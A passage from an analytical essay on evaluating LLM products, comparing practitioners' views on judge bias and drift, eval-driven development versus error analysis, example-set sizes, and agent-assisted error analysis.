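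This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. That judge was far worse than the shop's, so this is an extreme case. But Yan's one-line change also replaces one model with another, so the team should label some of the new model's outputs before trusting the comparison.

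### Keeping the labels up to date

All of these corrections need human labels, which strongly supports Yan's claim that judges amplify a team's labelling but can't replace it. The labels also go out of date because the inputs, the product and the judge all change.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when a team replaces a judge with the next version of the same model. They had old and new versions of three models score machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, while the new Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each one. A team that read only the justifications could easily have missed the repeated scores.

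*Who Drifted*, another 2026 paper, proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with human labels and rerunning the judge on it. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the judge. Zhang and Yang's version of the check takes only about 200 calls to the judge.

A fixed set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of input. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with people, which can happen even when the judge stays the same. If the shop began selling gift cards, for example, customers would ask about refunds that the judge's prompt didn't cover. The judge would still have 80 percent recall on the old labels, but the team would have to label new replies to find out whether it did as well on those.

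Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix checked its judges against human raters every week during its test. At least three people labelled each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. Netflix would retune a judge if it scored more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on any measure of agreement with the majority label. No judge did so during the five weeks, but the reviewers still found faults that did not show up in the agreement figures. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a fault recurred, Netflix's writers revised the labelling guidelines and the company retuned the judges to match.

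## Where do other practitioners disagree?

Few people who write about evals defend the belief that Yan attacks. Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning through his company DeepLearning.AI, tells teams to start with rough evals, improve them in rounds and gradually move the work from people to automated checks. The O'Reilly article criticizing dashboards of AI judges also supports Yan's position. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), Husain said the most common misconception is that a team can buy a tool and "it'll do the eval for you". He added that people want this so much that companies sell it, but that it doesn't work.

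Husain and Shankar's support isn't fully independent, since Yan calls them friends and his essay promotes the course they sell. That makes their rejection of one of his main practices more telling. They don't name him in doing so, and neither do the critics of evals or the Anthropic engineers discussed below. All of them are stating their own opinions rather than replying to Yan.

### Should evals come before the feature?

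Yan wants teams to define success as evals before they build a feature. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no." They argue that a language model, unlike ordinary software with its predictable failures, can fail in endless ways, so a team that writes its evals first may get stuck deciding what to measure, or measure things that have no effect on quality. They recommend starting with error analysis, which means reading traces (the full records of interactions), noting what went wrong, and grouping and counting the failure modes. The team then writes evals for the errors it finds.

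On the podcast, Husain gave examples of the problems such reading reveals, using traces from Nurture Boss, an AI assistant for apartment managers. One person asked for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant checked the listings, said it had none and politely ended the conversation. Husain noted that it should have handed the person to a human, because the product is supposed to win tenants. Another person split sentences across several text messages, and the assistant mishandled the fragments. In a third conversation, the assistant offered a virtual tour that didn't exist.

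A careful team might have predicted the invented tour. But an accuracy eval written in advance would probably have passed the reply about the study, and few people would think to test for sentences split across text messages.

Yan seems to be on both sides of this dispute. His scientific cycle starts with looking at data, and his AlignEval app hides the criteria screen until the user has labelled some outputs. Setting criteria in advance is compatible with looking at data first if the two approaches apply to different criteria. Before the shop builds its order-cancelling feature, it already knows that the bot must cancel the right order and mustn't announce a cancellation until the order system confirms it. (Husain and Shankar use much the same checks as an example in their guide *AI Evals*.) It doesn't yet know how the bot will handle a customer who wants to cancel one item out of three,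 or who says "cancel" about a parcel that has already arrived.

So the team could first write the checks it already knows it needs, then build the crude version that Yan recommends as a baseline, read its outputs and write the remaining evals. Husain and Shankar allow the first step as an exception, for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors.

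Husain and Shankar still differ from Yan in wanting a team to ask whether a failure is worth the effort before it writes any eval. Shankar said on the podcast that she usually ends up with only four to seven judges for a product, because many failures disappear once someone adds a missing instruction to the prompt. Eval-driven development doesn't include this step, so a team that follows it too literally could build judges for problems that one line in the prompt would have fixed.

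Anthropic's guide of January 2026 recommends eval-driven development by name. Its engineers point out that two people can read the same specification and disagree about how the AI should handle unusual cases, and that writing an eval forces them to decide. They also warn that a team that waits too long has to work out its success criteria from a system that is already running. Another reason, which applies mostly to companies at the frontier, is that Anthropic often builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. Evals that today's model fails will show which of those features a new model can support.

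But the same guide tells teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks "drawn from real failures", and to look for them in the bug tracker and the support queue. So in practice Anthropic also combines the two approaches. It can write more of its criteria in advance because many of its examples are agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and their results are often easy to check. For example, a team can check whether a flight appears in the airline's booking database. Even then, the criteria can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the test allowed for.

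Maggie Konstanty, a practitioner interviewed by MLOps Community, would simulate users and build evals from the beginning, but she still expects to discover other failure modes after the product ships. That also seems the most sensible reading of Yan's argument.

### How much process does a product need?

In September 2025, practitioners argued on X about whether most products need evals at all. Ben's Bites, a newsletter for people who build with AI, collected the main posts. In one of them, *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, the head of AgentOps, a startup that had raised money to sell evals, argues that most AI teams need logging, quality assurance and taste instead.

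The post is less opposed to Yan than its title suggests. The writer complains that vendors sell generic scores, such as "relevancy" and "toxicity", and can't supply expertise about a customer's product. In one of the writer's examples, a consumer goods company wanted to survey simulated customers instead of real ones. The writer would ask both groups the same questions and use a standard statistical test to compare the answers, which needs no judge or dashboard. That is a good product eval, and the writer says the best way to build evals is to build them yourself.

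The writer is more pessimistic than Yan about labelling, because engineers and product managers don't want to do it, and when an AI video-editing company hires experienced editors to rank its outputs, the editors disagree about what quality means. These are real problems, but relying on taste doesn't avoid them, since the company would still have to decide which editor's taste to follow.

Much of the argument was about Anthropic's Claude Code. The podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, paraphrased one of Claude Code's leading engineers as saying, "We don't do evals, we just vibe." Claude Code was very successful, so some people concluded that evals were unnecessary. One product manager had been promoting evals at work, so his boss raised the claim with him.

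Shankar replied on the podcast, and in a post called *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, that the team was doing evals under another name. Anthropic had already tested the underlying models on many coding benchmarks. She also guessed that the team watched how people used the product and passed on every fault employees noticed, though she acknowledged she didn't know. Ben's Bites compared "we don't do evals" to a science-fiction film that claims to have no computer-generated effects. In *Evals are the new PRD* (product requirements document), Ankur Goyal, whose company Braintrust sells eval software, calls the claim about Claude Code factually incorrect, because trying a product and judging the result is already a form of eval.

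This reply works partly because it defines evals so broadly. If every considered impression counts as an eval, nobody can build a product without evals, and the advice to use them means very little. Yan's product evals are repeatable tests, and by that standard Claude Code probably did start without them. Anthropic says it first improved the product through fast changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering. Its engineers say that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition, but that this approach starts to fail once a product is in use and growing.

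Claude Code's early success is also hard to copy. Husain pointed out that the developers of a coding agent are experts in what it produces and use it all day. Goyal similarly notes that both his parents are doctors and he understands almost nothing when they discuss work, so he couldn't judge a medical product by trying it. Husain is suspicious even of teams that say they use their own product, because many don't use it intensively enough to learn much. The shop's engineers, for example, might test the support bot every day without ever having tried to return a coat.

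Close contact with users didn't prevent six weeks of quality complaints at Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company shipped three unrelated changes to the product in March and April 2026, including the limit on reply length discussed above. Each affected different users at different times, so people reported different symptoms. Neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evals revealed the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the company explained them, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by its earlier responses. A team that relies on customers to report faults will lose some of them before they report anything.

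#### Testing before release or watching afterwards

Some critics would put more of the effort into monitoring the live product. In *Thoughts on Evals*, the monitoring company Raindrop argues that evals built from past failures end up covering only problems the team already knows about. Raindrop would use about 100 cases to catch known faults, then release the change to a small share of users and watch for signs of trouble, such as frustration or an agent stuck in a loop. It uses evals to test its own product, and the post's writer admits an incentive to favour monitoring. The post responds to one by Goyal, who has his own incentive and argued that A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, are no longer enough and that "the future is evals".

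The objection about known problems is a good one, and it applies to Husain and Shankar's approach as well as Yan's, which is why all three tell teams to keep reading new traces after launch. But Raindrop's alternative works best for products with a lot of traffic. Raindrop gives the example of sending 1 percent of users to a new model. If the shop has 2,000 support conversations a day, the new model would handle 20 of them, and at a 5 percent defect rate about one would be bad. The shop would need 20 days to collect 400 conversations, while an eval could produce as many test replies in about an hour.

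LLM judges and A/B tests also serve different purposes. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company ships a positive result from only about 12 percent of its A/B tests. Spotify therefore uses judges to help decide which ideas to test with real users, and uses the tests to improve the judges.

#### Five examples or two hundred?

Practitioners' advice on how many examples to collect varies by a factor of 40:

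| Source | Suggested size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | About 5 examples | A first, rough eval |
| Anthropic | 20 to 50 tasks | A first test set for an agent |
| Raindrop | About 100 cases | Catching known faults before release |
| Yan | 200 or more labels, with 50 to 100 fails | Aligning and testing a judge |

Most of the difference in how many examples people recommend comes from their purpose. Ng suggests starting with five examples because teams put off building evals when they expect a large initial investment, and Anthropic's engineers see teams delay because they think they need hundreds of tasks. Five examples are enough to expose a glaring fault. If the shop's bot fails on 20 percent of questions, five random questions have a 67 percent chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails on 5 percent, the chance is only 23 percent. Five good replies would also prove little, since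 Wilson's 95 percent interval for the failure rate would run from zero to 43 percent.

Anthropic's range suits early development for a related reason. A single change often has a large effect at that stage. If a new prompt fixes ten of 30 tasks and breaks none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2 percent of the time. A mature product usually improves by a point or two at a time, which is too little to detect with 30 tasks. Five examples are also too few to tell whether a judge catches 80 percent of failures or 50. A team can therefore follow Ng's advice in its first week and Yan's once it wants to rely on a judge.

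Time estimates differ too. Shankar said she usually spends three to four days on the first round, including error analysis, labelling and a few judges, and then perhaps 30 minutes a week. The team in Yan's guide took about four weeks to build its harness. Shankar may have a reason to estimate low, because she sells a course that promises to make this work manageable, but she also has more practice than most teams, so both figures could be accurate. A first-time team should probably plan for closer to four weeks.

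### Can AI agents run the process?

Practitioners disagree about whether an agent can read the traces and decide what is wrong. Nobody in this debate objects to having an agent write a harness or a labelling app. Nurture Boss made its own app for reading traces within a few hours. Agents already do much of the engineering at some companies. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works through the chat service Slack, now lands 65 percent of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes.

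In September 2025, Rachitsky asked Shankar whether an agent with enough context might eventually write the first notes on traces. "Oh, no. No, no, no," she answered, though she thought models could help with other parts of error analysis. She was willing to bet ChatGPT would miss the error in the conversation about the virtual tour, because it wouldn't know the property didn't offer one.

The tour example is weaker than it looks, because a team can give an agent a list of the tours each property offers, and today's agents can search a company's records. The conversation about the study is a better example, because the assistant's facts were right but the conversation didn't do what the business wanted. The team could write that requirement down too, but only once somebody had recognised it, and Shankar's research on criteria drift suggests that people often recognise such requirements only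 when they see the output.

Her practice has since moved some way towards automation. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) published a set of "skills", instructions that a coding agent can load for a particular job. Some help the agent audit a team's existing evals, write judge prompts or check a judge against human labels. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) explains how the Error Discovery skill divides the reading between a person and an agent. The person reads traces in a review app and writes notes. The agent turns the notes into a list of failure modes, checks earlier traces for each new failure mode and chooses which examples the person should read next.

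The agent sorts and searches the traces, while a person still decides what counts as a failure. This could save a lot of time, particularly when someone notices a fault in the fiftieth trace and has to go back over the first 49. As with any active learning, though, the team still needs some random traces.

Anthropic's plugin for Claude Code gives the agent more of the initiative. It has one command for building evals and another for improving a product against them. Husain (2026), in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, describes trying it with Isaac Flath on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. The plugin listed several possible failures and had them choose one to turn into an eval. It recommended the rules for transferring calls, but they hadn't read any conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether this was a real problem. They accepted the recommendation because they thought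 a typical user would.

The plugin then prompted them to skim long conversations in a text file and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them only the totals and prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently. In the finished eval, a conversation passed only if it passed all four checks. Checking whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once before transferring the call needed a judge, but code could handle the other three, such as whether the assistant stayed silent during the transfer. Husain, like Yan, would have separated the four checks.

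But the plugin also found real problems, including failures to hand callers to a human. Husain says it performed better than any other single-pass tool he has seen for finding issues, and that it caught some that other automated approaches had missed. He had reason to be sceptical after publishing *Do Automated Evals Work?* in July 2026, which compared automated results with people's labels on 100 traces. The fault in the conversation about the study was also a missed handoff, so agents may be getting better at noticing failures that depend on what a business wants.

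One livestream can't show how many faults the plugin missed or how often its suggestions were wrong. Husain, who has a competing set of skills and a course with more than 5,000 students, advises waiting before using the plugin. But his specific complaints are easy to check, and the plugin's author told Husain he would update it in response. Yan now works for the company that makes the plugin.

Other companies also have the agent make proposals for a person to approve. *Towards Automating Eval Engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) introduces a skill from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. The skill reads a product's code and traces, suggests abilities to test and interviews the user, who approves each eval. Datadog, a monitoring company, offers an agent that does what the company calls "first-pass error analysis" and leaves people to choose which of the agent's examples and evals to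 keep.

These products keep a person in charge, but having that person approve a list of evals instead of writing one invites the rubber-stamp effect. The list also can't show what the agent overlooked. If the shop's agent proposes evals for tone, refunds and delivery times, a busy manager may approve all three without learning that the bot ignores customers who write in Spanish. With the Error Discovery skill, the manager would at least have to read some conversations first.
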